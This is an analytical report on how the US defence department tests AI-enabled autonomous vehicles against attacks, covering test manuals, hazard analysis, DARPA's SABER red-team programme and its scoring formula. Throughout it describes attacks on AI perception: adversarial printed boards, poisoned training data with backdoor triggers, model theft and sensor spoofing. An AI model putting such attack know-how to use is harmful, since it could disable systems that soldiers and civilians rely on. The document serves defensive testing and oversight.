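Learned models are much harder to verify. The proof is short for the linear model in the section on evasion. The allowed perturbation can move the score by at most 2, so it cannot reverse the decision on an image that scores above 2 or below −2. In a deep network, many neurons are either switched off or pass on their input, and a perturbation may switch some from one state to the other. A verifier may have to consider both states for each neuron that could switch, and 50 such neurons have about a thousand trillion combinations. Good tools can rule out most of these without checking each one. The Department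 of Defense cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is still far smaller than large modern models.

Formal verification has three further problems. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail on the vehicle. Retraining changes the parameters, so engineers must repeat the proof. Most seriously, many important properties cannot be stated precisely. Nobody can define mathematically what every possible lorry looks like, so nobody can prove that a model will recognise them all. Formal verification is therefore most useful for the simple software around the model, where a proof also reduces the number of tests needed.

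### Hazard analysis before a flight test

Proofs and searches both depend on someone having thought of the right danger. Hazard analysis is a structured way to do that thinking. The Department of Defense recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control, even if no component has broken. It has four steps, shown here for the supply vehicle:

1. **Define the losses.** The army could lose the cargo or the vehicle, or the vehicle could injure someone. One hazard that leads to injury is moving towards a person without enough room to stop.
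2. **Draw the control structure.** The operator instructs the planner, the planner instructs the brake controller, and the sensors report back to all of them.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** Each command can be unsafe in four ways. The vehicle may fail to brake for a person, brake when it should not (under mortar fire, for example), brake too late, or release the brakes too soon.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** The vehicle might brake too late because the lidar is being spoofed, because the computer is overloaded, or because the planner and the operator each think that the other is in control.

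Every cause identified in the fourth step can become a test case. The method was designed for safety, but it also works well for studying attacks, because an analyst can ask whether an enemy could bring about each cause.

The September guidebook describes how a team applied STPA in 2023 to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews and was about to fly. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. For example, protection against leaving the safe flight envelope was inadequate, and it was sometimes unclear how control passed between the human and the software. The manoeuvre meant to make this handover safe might itself have been dangerous.

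This is strong evidence that the ordinary reviews had missed a lot, but weaker evidence for STPA in particular, because no second team examined the same aircraft with a different method, and any fresh group of experts might have found some of the issues. The 49 changes to the test procedures made the flight test safer, but an ambiguous handover could still cause trouble in service unless someone also changed the aircraft or its operating instructions. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't show which of the 50 issues matters most.

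### Whether a tester could use the guidance

The Department of Defense lists 13 methods for dealing with exploitable vulnerabilities, including most of those above, but acknowledges that few proven techniques exist. Adversarial testing is the most direct method, and the September guidebook covers it in about two pages. The guidebook advises testers to probe the system repeatedly with diverse attacks, simulate realistic adversaries, and check each layer of defence. It also warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

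This is good advice, but it isn't specific enough to run a test from. It doesn't specify what the attackers know, which attacks to include, how many trials to run, what to measure or when to stop. The only technical reference is a 2018 paper on searching simulated traffic for situations that make a self-driving car fail. Its method is useful for testing a planner but doesn't help with poisoned data or stolen models.

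The following instruction for one attack on the supply vehicle would be specific enough, though the numbers are invented:

- Two engineers with a captured copy of the vision model have ten working days to design a printed board, up to one metre square, that makes the vehicle stop on a clear road.
- They must start from at least 20 different patterns and include at least one attack designed against the vehicle's own defences.
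- Their five best boards go to the range, with five random patterns for comparison. The vehicle approaches each board 20 times.
- The vehicle fails if any one of the engineers' boards stops it more than twice.

The vehicle would fail about 96 percent of such tests against a board that works 30 percent of the time, but only about a third against one that works 10 percent of the time. A programme that wants to detect weaker attacks therefore needs more approaches. Guidance could set out a dozen instructions like this for common attacks and let each programme adjust the numbers.

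The February guidebook is more helpful on method, particularly worst-case testing, but it leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a later edition of the Pentagon's guidebook on cyber testing. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, listed an online appendix on AI-enabled systems for August of that year.

Cyber testing has since gained firmer rules. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported that Manual 5000.103 sets policy and procedures for all the department's systems. DTE&A expects cyber testers to map every point where an attacker could get in and assess the risk to the mission. That should cover a tampered model file or a break-in at the database. But a printed board beside the road doesn't touch any network, so a programme office could reasonably conclude that it isn't a cyber problem.

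## Operational and live fire testing

Cyber testing may miss an attack that uses a printed board beside the road, but live fire testing should cover it. Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense issued on 9 December 2024, requires live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to include evasion and several other attacks on the AI. The manual binds the whole department, unlike the two guidebooks for developmental testing. It also covers unarmed systems, so it applies to the supply vehicle.

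The manual seems to be unchanged since then. In July 2026, the Department of War's list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no amendment, and in early September its *DoW Issuances* showed none to the parent instruction, 5000.98. A rewrite may be coming, though, because the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy and manuals.

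The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must enforce the manual on programmes for which that official makes the main decisions. This is part of what the Defense Science Board wanted the acquisition office to do, although the manual's rules cover testing systems, not designing them.

### Five kinds of attack on the AI

Congress made live fire testing one of DOT&E's duties in 1986, after revelations about the testing of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). For AI-enabled systems, the manual adds five items unrelated to shells. The last column of the table below shows how testers might apply each item to the supply vehicle.

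| Item | The manual's definition | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-AI techniques | None | Any attack aimed at the AI, such as a sign that sends the vehicle the wrong way |
| Data poisoning | Manipulating data used in training, validation or testing | Train a second model on poisoned data and drive the vehicle with it |
| Interrogation | Querying an AI system to get information or responses | Query the model from a captured vehicle to find images that make it stop |
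| Evasion | Deceiving an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results or fails in its intended function | Put printed boards beside the road |
| Extraction | Retrieving specific information or features from data using AI | Try to copy the model or recover its training images |

The definitions are a weak point. The definition of extraction would cover a program that counts lorries in satellite photographs, which isn't an attack. The context makes the intended meaning fairly clear, but a contractor who wanted to avoid a test could dispute it.

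Testers must also consider the larger attack surface that machine learning creates in the data, the model and the sensors. This should cover attacks that the list doesn't name, such as editing the parameters in a model file, although a duty to "consider" them is weaker than a duty to "include" them.

Live fire testers could test data poisoning even though the enemy would have done it years earlier. They usually test a shell by setting it off against the vehicle and examining the damage, without waiting to see whether it hits, and they could treat poisoning the same way. They would add doctored images to a copy of the training data, train a second model on it, install that model in a vehicle and put the backdoor's trigger on a barricade. If the radar and the braking monitor still stop the vehicle in time, the backdoor might prevent a delivery without killing anyone. The test would measure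 how much harm a successful attack does, but not how likely an enemy is to succeed. Testers would also need several poisoned models because, according to the manual, the same training data can produce different models in different training runs.

The compulsory list appears only in the manual's rules for live fire testing. It would not apply if a programme office decided that a cheap, uncrewed vehicle needed no live fire programme. The rules for testing the AI model itself list performance under adversarial attack only as something that testing "may include".

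Some protection would remain, because both operational and live fire test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits. The manual's examples are hallucinations and accidental or malicious data poisoning. It tells planners to account for such conditions by choosing test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)", a confusing instruction that a planner could take as permission to stay inside the limits. Testing on both sides of the limits would make more sense. For example, if the designers expect the supply vehicle to withstand 30 minutes of jamming, testers should also jam it for 31 minutes and for 90.

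### Soldiers in the test

Operational testing is the best chance to study attacks on the operator because the system's intended users take part. Under the manual, evaluators assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it operates outside its normal limits, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Evaluators also assess users' confidence in the system.

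The manual doesn't link these requirements to enemy action. A test team could satisfy both sets of rules by measuring operators' confidence on a range with no simulated attack and running the evasion trials separately with engineers at the controls. But the team would not learn whether a platoon stops using its supply vehicles after a week of false obstacles.

DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. But testers can judge trust better from records of what operators do, because a soldier may report complete confidence in an autonomous vehicle and still send a driver along with it.

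### Four datasets

The manual divides the data for a learned model into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Check how well it is learning and tune its settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measure the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judge how it performs in realistic operations | Testers, but not developers |

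Withholding the last set matters even if the developers are honest, because picking the version that scores best on a shared test set tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose they build 20 versions of a vision model, each of which is right on 90 percent of images in the long run. They try all 20 on a shared test set of 1,000 images and submit the best. Chance alone moves each score by about one percentage point, so if the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8 percent. On 1,000 images the developers have never seen, that version will average 90 percent.

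Attacks make the problem worse. If the shared set includes photographs of 50 adversarial boards, the contractor can train the model to ignore those 50, but the enemy can print a different one. Independent test data should therefore contain attacks that the contractor has never seen. The manual requires the independent set to be operationally representative, include unfamiliar examples and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs", but it doesn't mention deliberate attacks in that requirement.

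The rule on overlap is also too easy to satisfy. The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three. Consecutive video frames are technically different instances, so testers could comply by putting frame 1,000 in the training set and frame 1,001 in the independent set, although the two are almost identical. Elsewhere, the manual suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data, which would expose this. Collecting the independent data in a different place, with a different camera crew, would be safer still.

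Boards also stop being secret as testers use them. When a board stops the vehicle, the contractor needs to know what happened in order to fix it. Once the testers hand over a photograph of the board, that board belongs with the shared data, and they need a new one for the next trial. The manual suggests that the independent set should grow over time, which would help if testers budget for it.

The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent", who helps build and maintain the test data. The manual doesn't specify who may serve, but an engineer on loan from the contractor would be a poor choice.

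### When a contractor withholds data

On paper, testers have broad access. The programme manager must ensure that testers can get the training data, the trained models and the associated data rights. Testers also advise on the contract, which can give them access to the network's architecture, parameters and training settings, and to the developer's computing environment.

The manual gives these duties to Pentagon officials, not to companies, and it sets no penalty for a contractor that refuses. The government's position therefore depends on the contract. If the programme office left data rights out, it can try to buy them later, when the contractor has no competitor and can charge what it likes. If it doesn't get them, the testers have to treat the model as a black box.

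This may do little harm to tests of evasion attacks, since attackers in the RAND experiment did nearly as well without inside knowledge of the model, but it prevents nearly all testing for poisoning, because testers can't train a poisoned copy of a model without its training data. They also can't confirm that the test set is independent if they have never seen the training data.

DOT&E has some leverage because it approves the test plans of programmes on its oversight list. It can refuse a plan that rests on missing data, or report afterwards that the testing was inadequate. But it seldom refuses plans. In fiscal 2025, it rejected only one test plan and one overall test strategy, both because there was too little money and staff to check the simulations, and neither over a contractor's AI data.

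### What the manual leaves out

The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. In 2024 this was a fairly honest admission that nobody knew how to test them properly, but the exclusion seems harder to defend two years later.

The manual would cover some versions of the supply vehicle more fully than others. One version might recognise obstacles with a model trained on labelled photographs, which the manual covers. A second might steer with a policy learned by trial and error, and a third might take its orders through a language model. The manual would still cover the vision software in both, but it has no procedures for the steering policy or the language model. It wouldn't require testers to put up a sign telling the third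 vehicle to proceed, even though such signs have worked in experiments. Its broad definition of evasion would fit that attack well if the manual didn't exclude language models.

Other Pentagon rules still require operational testing of these vehicles despite the exclusion. Testers would drive them, measure how many deliveries arrive and look for ordinary cyber weaknesses, but they wouldn't have to attack the part of the vehicle that makes decisions.

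The Pentagon's work on generative AI is growing quickly. The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its seven leading projects. One of them, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying it out. Such agents usually run on language models. The project covers development and experimentation, so it doesn't show how many agents units were using in 2026. The Pentagon also wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and the leading public models are generative. The systems it is fielding fastest are therefore likely to be generative ones, for which it has no AI-specific rules on operational testing.

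The manual doesn't define "other advanced types", which adds to the uncertainty. A programme manager could try to apply the phrase to almost any recent model.

### No attacker and no pass mark

Even for the models it covers, the manual lists kinds of attack without specifying how strong they should be. Suppose one team tests the supply vehicle against a single printed pattern from a public library, drives past it ten times, and the vehicle never stops. A second team gives two engineers a captured copy of the model and ten days, and one of their boards stops the vehicle on 12 of 20 approaches. Both teams have complied with the manual by including evasion, but a commander who read only the first team's results would be badly misled about how vulnerable the vehicle is.

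The manual requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and it mentions evaluating robustness against adversarial inputs, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them either.

This flexibility is defensible because a drone that scouts alone and a program that sorts photographs at headquarters face different enemies, and a single pass mark would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other. The manual calls for testers to set the scope of each test through a risk assessment, with support from intelligence staff. That is reasonable, but the manual could easily have required every test plan to describe its attackers and define failure, so that readers could at least see when a test had been easy.

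### Six phases of cyber testing

Pentagon cyber testers have a more developed routine. A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2020) divides their work into six phases, four in developmental testing and two in operational testing. The last column of the table shows what each phase would need in order to cover attacks on the AI.

| Phase | What cyber testers do | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
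| 1. Understand the requirements | Identify the security requirements and plan the tests | Add the attacker's knowledge of the model and access to its data |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | Map the ways into the system | Add training data, pretrained models and everything the sensors can see |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Look for weaknesses together with the developers | Attack the model with full knowledge of it, plant poison, scan for backdoors |
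| 4. Adversarial developmental test | Attack the system as an enemy would | Design attacks against the system's own defences |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine the system in realistic conditions, with its users' help | Check the model that is actually installed |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Attack during a realistic mission and measure the effect | Combine cyberattacks with physical attacks on perception |

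The Department of War's manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), now governs the developmental part. AFACPO's *MPM Update*, a notice about an acquisition process model, describes its procedure as iterative, so newer programmes may organise the first four phases differently.

Phase 1 needs only a few extra questions. Phases 2 to 4 need people who understand machine learning, because a specialist in network intrusion may not know how to design a printed patch or recognise poisoned data.

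Phase 5 is easy to overlook. Engineers often compress a model so that it runs on a small vehicle's computer, and the compressed version can make different mistakes. Manual 5000.101 has testers consider this possibility. It also mentions differential testing, in which testers give the same inputs to two similar programs and look for disagreements. Testers could give 10,000 attacked images to the original and compressed models to quickly check whether the earlier results still hold for the compressed one.

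The biggest change would come in phase 6. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), a set of slides on that instruction, lists people whom operational cyber tests may need to involve, including operators, network defenders, system administrators and the help desk. When defenders are involved, testers can measure how long they take to notice an intrusion. The supply vehicle's vision model has no such defender. When a board fools it, the network shows nothing unusual, and the first person to notice may be the soldier waiting for ammunition. A test of the AI would have to record whether anyone noticed the attack at all.

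An enemy could also combine the two kinds of attack by stealing the model over a network and using it to design the board. A cyber team that stops after copying the file would report a data theft, and a range team without the model would try weaker boards. Neither would discover that the theft let the enemy halt the convoy. Designing a good board takes days, so the cyber team should attempt the theft well before the trial and give the range team whatever it gets.

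### What the testing office has published

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, dated March 2026, covers Pentagon testing broadly but includes very little on attacks against AI. Its executive summary contains no result for evasion, poisoning or extraction against any named system. Its comparison of non-kinetic threats covers cyber, the electromagnetic spectrum, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but has no separate category for attacks on AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee also requested a report on testing the survivability of AI systems, which DOT&E lists as complete, but the list gives only the title and status.

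The general results are not reassuring. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The share judged survivable was higher than the 30 percent of the previous nine years, but the systems change from year to year, and 12 are too few to show a trend. Even if the true rate were still 30 percent, there would be about a 12 percent chance that six or more of 12 systems would be judged survivable.

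DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The limitations it found included safety restrictions, unrealistic range conditions, and networks or subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test. It also wants more jammers and other transmitters to reproduce the crowded signals of a modern battlefield. If testers can't yet reproduce ordinary jamming well, they are unlikely to have tested jamming together with attacks on a learned model. DOT&E also says cyber test teams need more expertise in AI-based attack and defence.

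On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). Readers now need a military access card to read them. The Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses.

POGO found that the files were still at their old web addresses on 17 August and has published copies. It argues that the removal appears to break two laws, one requiring an annual report with no distribution restrictions and another requiring the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation that month, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

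Hiding reports that anyone could download for years protects very little, although the Pentagon's worry that an enemy could combine details from them is plausible. The case for secrecy is stronger for future tests of AI, because an enemy could copy a pattern that fooled one detector and try it on others. DOT&E could withhold the patterns and still publish how many AI-enabled systems it had tested against each of the five items in its own manual, how much the attackers knew, and how many systems failed. This information would be of almost no use to an enemy, and it would let Congress see whether the tests are taking place.

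## Red-team exercises on autonomous vehicles

SABER, the DARPA programme that Nathaniel Bastian manages, is the Pentagon's main public effort to measure attacks on AI in the field. Its red team is due to attack a working ground vehicle and a working rotary-wing drone outdoors, using methods that range from printed objects to hacking and jamming.

### Why DARPA started the programme

DARPA invited proposals for Bastian's programme in March 2025 on the premise that nobody had demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. Most published experiments had taken place in controlled settings, so the solicitation treats their results as an upper bound on what an enemy could achieve. An enemy might achieve more, because most of those experiments tried one method at a time, and a combination could do better than any single method. Bastian pointed out that no earlier work had combined physical,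 cyber and electronic attacks with attacks designed against the model.

DARPA's other premise was that the Pentagon, which had a six-phase routine for cyber testing, had no equivalent for red-teaming AI in the field. Bastian said the Pentagon lacked guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams, a place where they could attack vehicles physically and digitally at the same time, adequate tools, and procedures for combining attacks.

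In a notice reprinted by SAM Daily (2025), DARPA wrote that there was "no known reported ecosystem" for assessing deployed military AI against such attacks. Its programme page, *SABER*, refers instead to "a limited ability". The weaker claim is more accurate, since Australian scientists had already attacked British and American autonomous vehicles on a range in 2023.

### Combining four kinds of attack

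SABER's red team can use physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare methods. A physical attack changes the vehicle's surroundings, for instance with a decoy or a printed patch. Adversarial AI methods help design the attack, for instance by calculating which pattern will fool a detector. Cyber methods give the attackers access to the data, the model or the computers, and electronic warfare interferes with the sensors or the data they send. DARPA uses the term "AI kill chain" for a sequence of these steps, such as stealing a model and then using it to design a patch.

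The attack sequence has to end in an effect on the AI. Altering the model so that the vehicle steers badly counts, but taking over the steering directly doesn't, and neither does a cyberattack on the operators' command post. This rule keeps ordinary hacking from dominating the results. A real enemy would take the easiest route, though. If seizing the steering takes a day and fooling the vision model takes a month, SABER will measure only the attack on the vision model.

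Bastian, interviewed by SIGNAL Media, criticised earlier work as "overly focused on the model" and said it had neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes the same criticism of civilian practice, where red teams mostly look for flaws in individual generative models. It recommends multidisciplinary teams that examine how models, users and environments interact.

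SABER's team is supposed to have that mixture. Contractors build the tools, and a government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and research centres, carries out the attacks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) proposes building such teams out of existing cyber red teams, which already know how to imitate a realistic adversary and work under formal rules of engagement. Those rules matter more on a test range than in an office, because a vehicle that has misread the ground may run someone over, while a hacked server can be restored from a backup.

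### The two planned exercises

| | Ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' goal | Cross difficult terrain to a destination | Finish a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control, despite electronic attack |
| Attackers' goal | Stop the vehicle or slow it down | Make the mission fail |
| Main measure | Average speed while driving itself | Share of missions that succeed |
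| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Ordinary camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. Each experiment takes at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). In month one, the red team sets a baseline using only existing tools. It then adds the contractors' new tools, and DARPA expects the team's effectiveness score to rise 10, 20 and finally 40 percent above the baseline.

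Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new combined methods will assess these systems more effectively than a team without them. This schedule doesn't test that cleanly, because by month nine the team will have both better tools and eight months of practice on one vehicle, and either could raise the score. A comparison team with the old tools and the same amount of practice would separate the two effects, but DARPA's published plans don't include one.

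DARPA also expects methods developed on these two machines to carry over to new ones. The vehicle and the drone differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attacker can reach them. That variety is helpful if an attack works on both, but if it works on only one, nobody will be able to tell which of the five differences was responsible.

Average speed is convenient to measure, but testers who rely on it could miss some serious failures. A vehicle lured off course at full speed may score as well as an unattacked one, unless the testers count only progress towards the destination.

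The ground vehicle may come from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road driving. A prospective contractor assumed this in a question to DARPA. DARPA did not correct the assumption and replied that the red team would have to consider effects on multiple sensors. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reports that RACER's software can drive over rough ground without satellite navigation or a prepared map. If SABER uses that software, jamming satellite navigation alone may achieve very little.

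Both exercises focus on discriminative AI, which interprets data, for instance by labelling camera images. DARPA ruled out language models and told contractors to assume the machines would operate independently rather than in swarms. SABER is therefore unlikely to produce evidence about attacks in which printed instructions hijack a language-model planner or a captured drone misleads the other drones in its team.

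### The effectiveness score

DARPA scores the red team with one number:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

- **P** is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack.
- **T** is the time the team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **C** is the cost of preparing and delivering it, also from 0 to 1.
- **θP, θT and θC** are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each of the three matters.

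A more damaging attack lowers P, a faster one lowers T, and a cheaper one lowers C. Any of these makes the sum smaller and R larger. The lowest possible score is 1, for an attack that does no damage and takes the maximum time and money.

Suppose an attack cuts the ground vehicle's average speed from 8 to 4 metres per second, so P is 0.5. Let T be 0.6 and C be 0.4, with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The weighted sum is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.5, so R is 2.

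Bastian's slides call 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but 1/R falls as the risk from an attack rises. In this example 1/R is 0.5. If the red team then finds an attack that cuts the speed to 2 metres per second, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.2, the vehicle is in more danger, but 1/R falls to 0.275 and R rises to about 3.6. R would be a better proxy, or 1 − 1/R for a scale from 0 to 1. DARPA published the solicitation for Bastian's programme on the same day and left the claim about risk out of its metric section. R measures only how good an attack is, while the risk also depends on how likely an enemy is to try it and how much the army loses if it works.

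The slides also seem to define P differently for the drone. They divide the mission failure rate under attack by the success rate without an attack, while the solicitation divides performance by performance for any system. The difference is important. Take a drone that completes 80 percent of its missions when nobody attacks it, and keep T, C and the weights as before:

| | Weaker attack: 40% of missions succeed | Stronger attack: 20% of missions succeed |
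|---|---|---|
| P in the solicitation | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| R | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| P in the slides | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |
| R | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Under the slides' definition, a stronger attack lowers the red team's score. If every mission failed, P would be 1.25, although the solicitation limits it to between 0 and 1. The slides' definition is probably just a careless mistake, and the solicitation is the formal document. But Bastian's programme updated the solicitation in April 2025, so the March definitions may not be final.

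The score can mislead even with the right definition of P. An attack that costs nothing, takes no time and has no effect on the vehicle has P = 1, T = 0 and C = 0. With the weights above, it scores R = 2, the same as the attack that halved the vehicle's speed.

For the same reason, a team that starts at R = 2 could reach the 40 percent target by cutting T to 0.25 and C to 0.17, without slowing the vehicle any further. Cheaper attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but a commander told that attacks had become 40 percent more effective would probably imagine a slower vehicle. DARPA should report P, T and C separately. It may well intend to, since Bastian's slides plot them on three axes.

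The vehicle's score also isn't comparable with the drone's, because DARPA will set the scales for time and cost from each exercise's baseline and may change the weights between exercises.

### Contracts, schedule and results

DARPA has awarded at least three SABER contracts. Lockheed Martin won one worth up to $4.7 million, for which HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists 51 bids, and BAE Systems won one worth $3.9 million. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) noted in March that more awards might follow. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract. Kitware is developing physical attacks with a partner that specialises in autonomous systems, and will take part in the field tests.

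The contractors' job is to attack military AI, although that headline is about defending it. DARPA told bidders that making the target systems more robust was outside the programme's scope, but that the red team would share feedback with the systems' owners. If the owners use that feedback to fix a weakness between experiments, the score R may fall even though the red team has improved.

DARPA had told bidders to plan for a November 2025 start, but the Lockheed Martin and BAE contracts date from 1 February 2026. If the solicitation's timetable runs from that date, the ground exercise falls between June 2026 and February 2027 and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026. As of early December, DARPA does not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the experiments went ahead.

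### Trials in Australia and the United States

The closest public precedent is TORVICE, a trial that Australia, Britain and the United States held in South Australia. Savage (2024) reported for the defence publisher Janes that it ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023. Britain sent two Viking six-wheeled robots, and the United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with driving software the US Army had developed.

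The unarmed vehicles stood in for mobile rocket launchers and other uncrewed vehicles. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their navigation and timing. The trial tested whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to their network. The UK government reported that the vehicles carried out many missions, including route reconnaissance.

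The attackers came from a different country than the vehicles, which is a strength of this exercise design. Engineers who have spent years on a vehicle may be reluctant to expose its weaknesses and may share its designers' assumptions about what an enemy would do, while a visiting team has less reason to hold back.

The three governments have published almost nothing about what they found. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said the purpose was to "identify and resolve vulnerabilities", but none of the public statements names a vulnerability, a success rate or a repair. An American official spoke of "rigorous red teaming", which outsiders can't check. The statements describe attacks on sensors and signals but don't mention adversarial patches, poisoned data or stolen models. TORVICE shows that allies could organise a month of attacks on autonomous vehicles, but it doesn't contradict DARPA's claim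 that nobody had demonstrated attacks on the AI itself in the field.

The Robot Report describes an older civilian trial in which American engineers fed false satellite navigation signals to an automated vehicle on a test track and moved it 10 metres off course, enough to drive it off the road. They could also make it turn early or late. But their equipment took the real signal from an antenna on the vehicle and broadcast the false one to the vehicle's receiver, which gave them full control of that receiver, so an enemy at the roadside would have a harder job. One of the engineers said that most automated vehicles combine satellite navigation with other sensors.

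Some events that sound like red-teaming have a different purpose. In the US Army's Operation Jailbreak, defence companies hacked into each other's autonomous systems (Ceder, 2026, *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*). The aim was to get the machines to communicate, not to test whether they could survive an attack. The companies may have found security flaws, but an exercise that rewards a working connection gives participants no reason to look for an attack that stops the vehicle.

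### How much the attackers should know

The SABER solicitation rules out giving the red team passwords, model parameters or sensors with backdoors already installed. The team has to break in, steal what it needs or manage without it. But DARPA told bidders that the exercises would compare several levels of access, from white-box, with full knowledge of the model, to "hidden-box", in which the attackers presumably can't even query it. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the team gets fuller access only in certain runs or gains it by hacking.

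Giving attackers full knowledge makes better use of a short exercise. If a team spends five days of a seven-day experiment breaking into a database, it has two days left to attack the vehicle. Full knowledge is also realistic for any vehicle that an enemy might capture. But a team that starts with full knowledge can't show how much work an enemy would have to do to get it.

Comparing levels of access helps the vehicle's owners decide whether to spend money on keeping its model secret. If a red team stops the vehicle in 16 of 20 runs with a copy of the model and in 4 of 20 without one, the owners have a strong reason to pay for encryption that protects the model even after the vehicle is captured. If the red team still succeeds in 15 runs without the model, the money would be better spent on the vehicle's defences.

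The order of the runs matters in such a comparison, because people can't forget a model they have studied. The team should start with the least access and work up, or the organisers should use separate teams. If one team works up, some of its improvement will come from practice rather than from the added access.

Data poisoning needs a different test arrangement. A bidder asked whether the vehicle's owners would be sure to retrain their model on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA answered that there were no guarantees, but that it would test poisoned data pipelines. Leaving the retraining to chance is realistic, but the owners might never use the poisoned images during a nine-month exercise, and the testers would then not learn what the poison does. Testers would learn more by testing the owners' checks separately and driving the vehicle with a deliberately poisoned copy of the model,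 as live fire testers could.

### When a red team finds nothing

A red team may find nothing because the vehicle is strong or because the team is weak, so a clean report is of very little use unless the reader knows how good the team is. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a vehicle has a serious weakness, and a red team then finds nothing. If the team would find such a weakness 60 percent of the time, the commander should lower the estimate to about 29 percent. If the team would find it only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

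Organisers can measure a red team's skill by planting weaknesses in a copy of the vehicle without telling the team. A team that finds six out of ten has shown some skill, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The results can also show that a team is good in only one area. If a team found all five flaws in the network but none of the five in the vision model, it should not be trusted to clear the vision model.

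Sometimes an attack fails because it is broken. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes SABRE, a defence for image classifiers that is unconnected with DARPA's programme. SABRE's developers reported that the best attacks succeeded only 11 percent of the time, and a leading security conference accepted their paper. But their evaluation contained a bug, and changing one line of code raised the attack's success rate to 100 percent.

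SABRE's reported accuracy was higher under attack than without one, which was a clue that the evaluation was flawed. A similar result in a field test would be a supply vehicle completing more deliveries on days with jamming than on days without it. Testers who see this should first check that the jammer was on. They should also include an attack that is almost certain to work, such as covering the camera. If even that has no effect, something is wrong with the test or with how they are recording the results.

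The number of runs also limits what an exercise can show. If 20 attacks all fail, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that those attacks work less than about 14 percent of the time, by the same calculation as for deliveries without a failure. A success rate of 10 percent would be consistent with that result, and it might be enough for an enemy who can attack a convoy every day.

### What secrecy costs

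SABER is largely secret. Participants in the field experiments need Secret clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. These rules keep out many people who know the subject well. For example, the researchers at Keio University in Japan who helped hide real cars from a lidar would not qualify.

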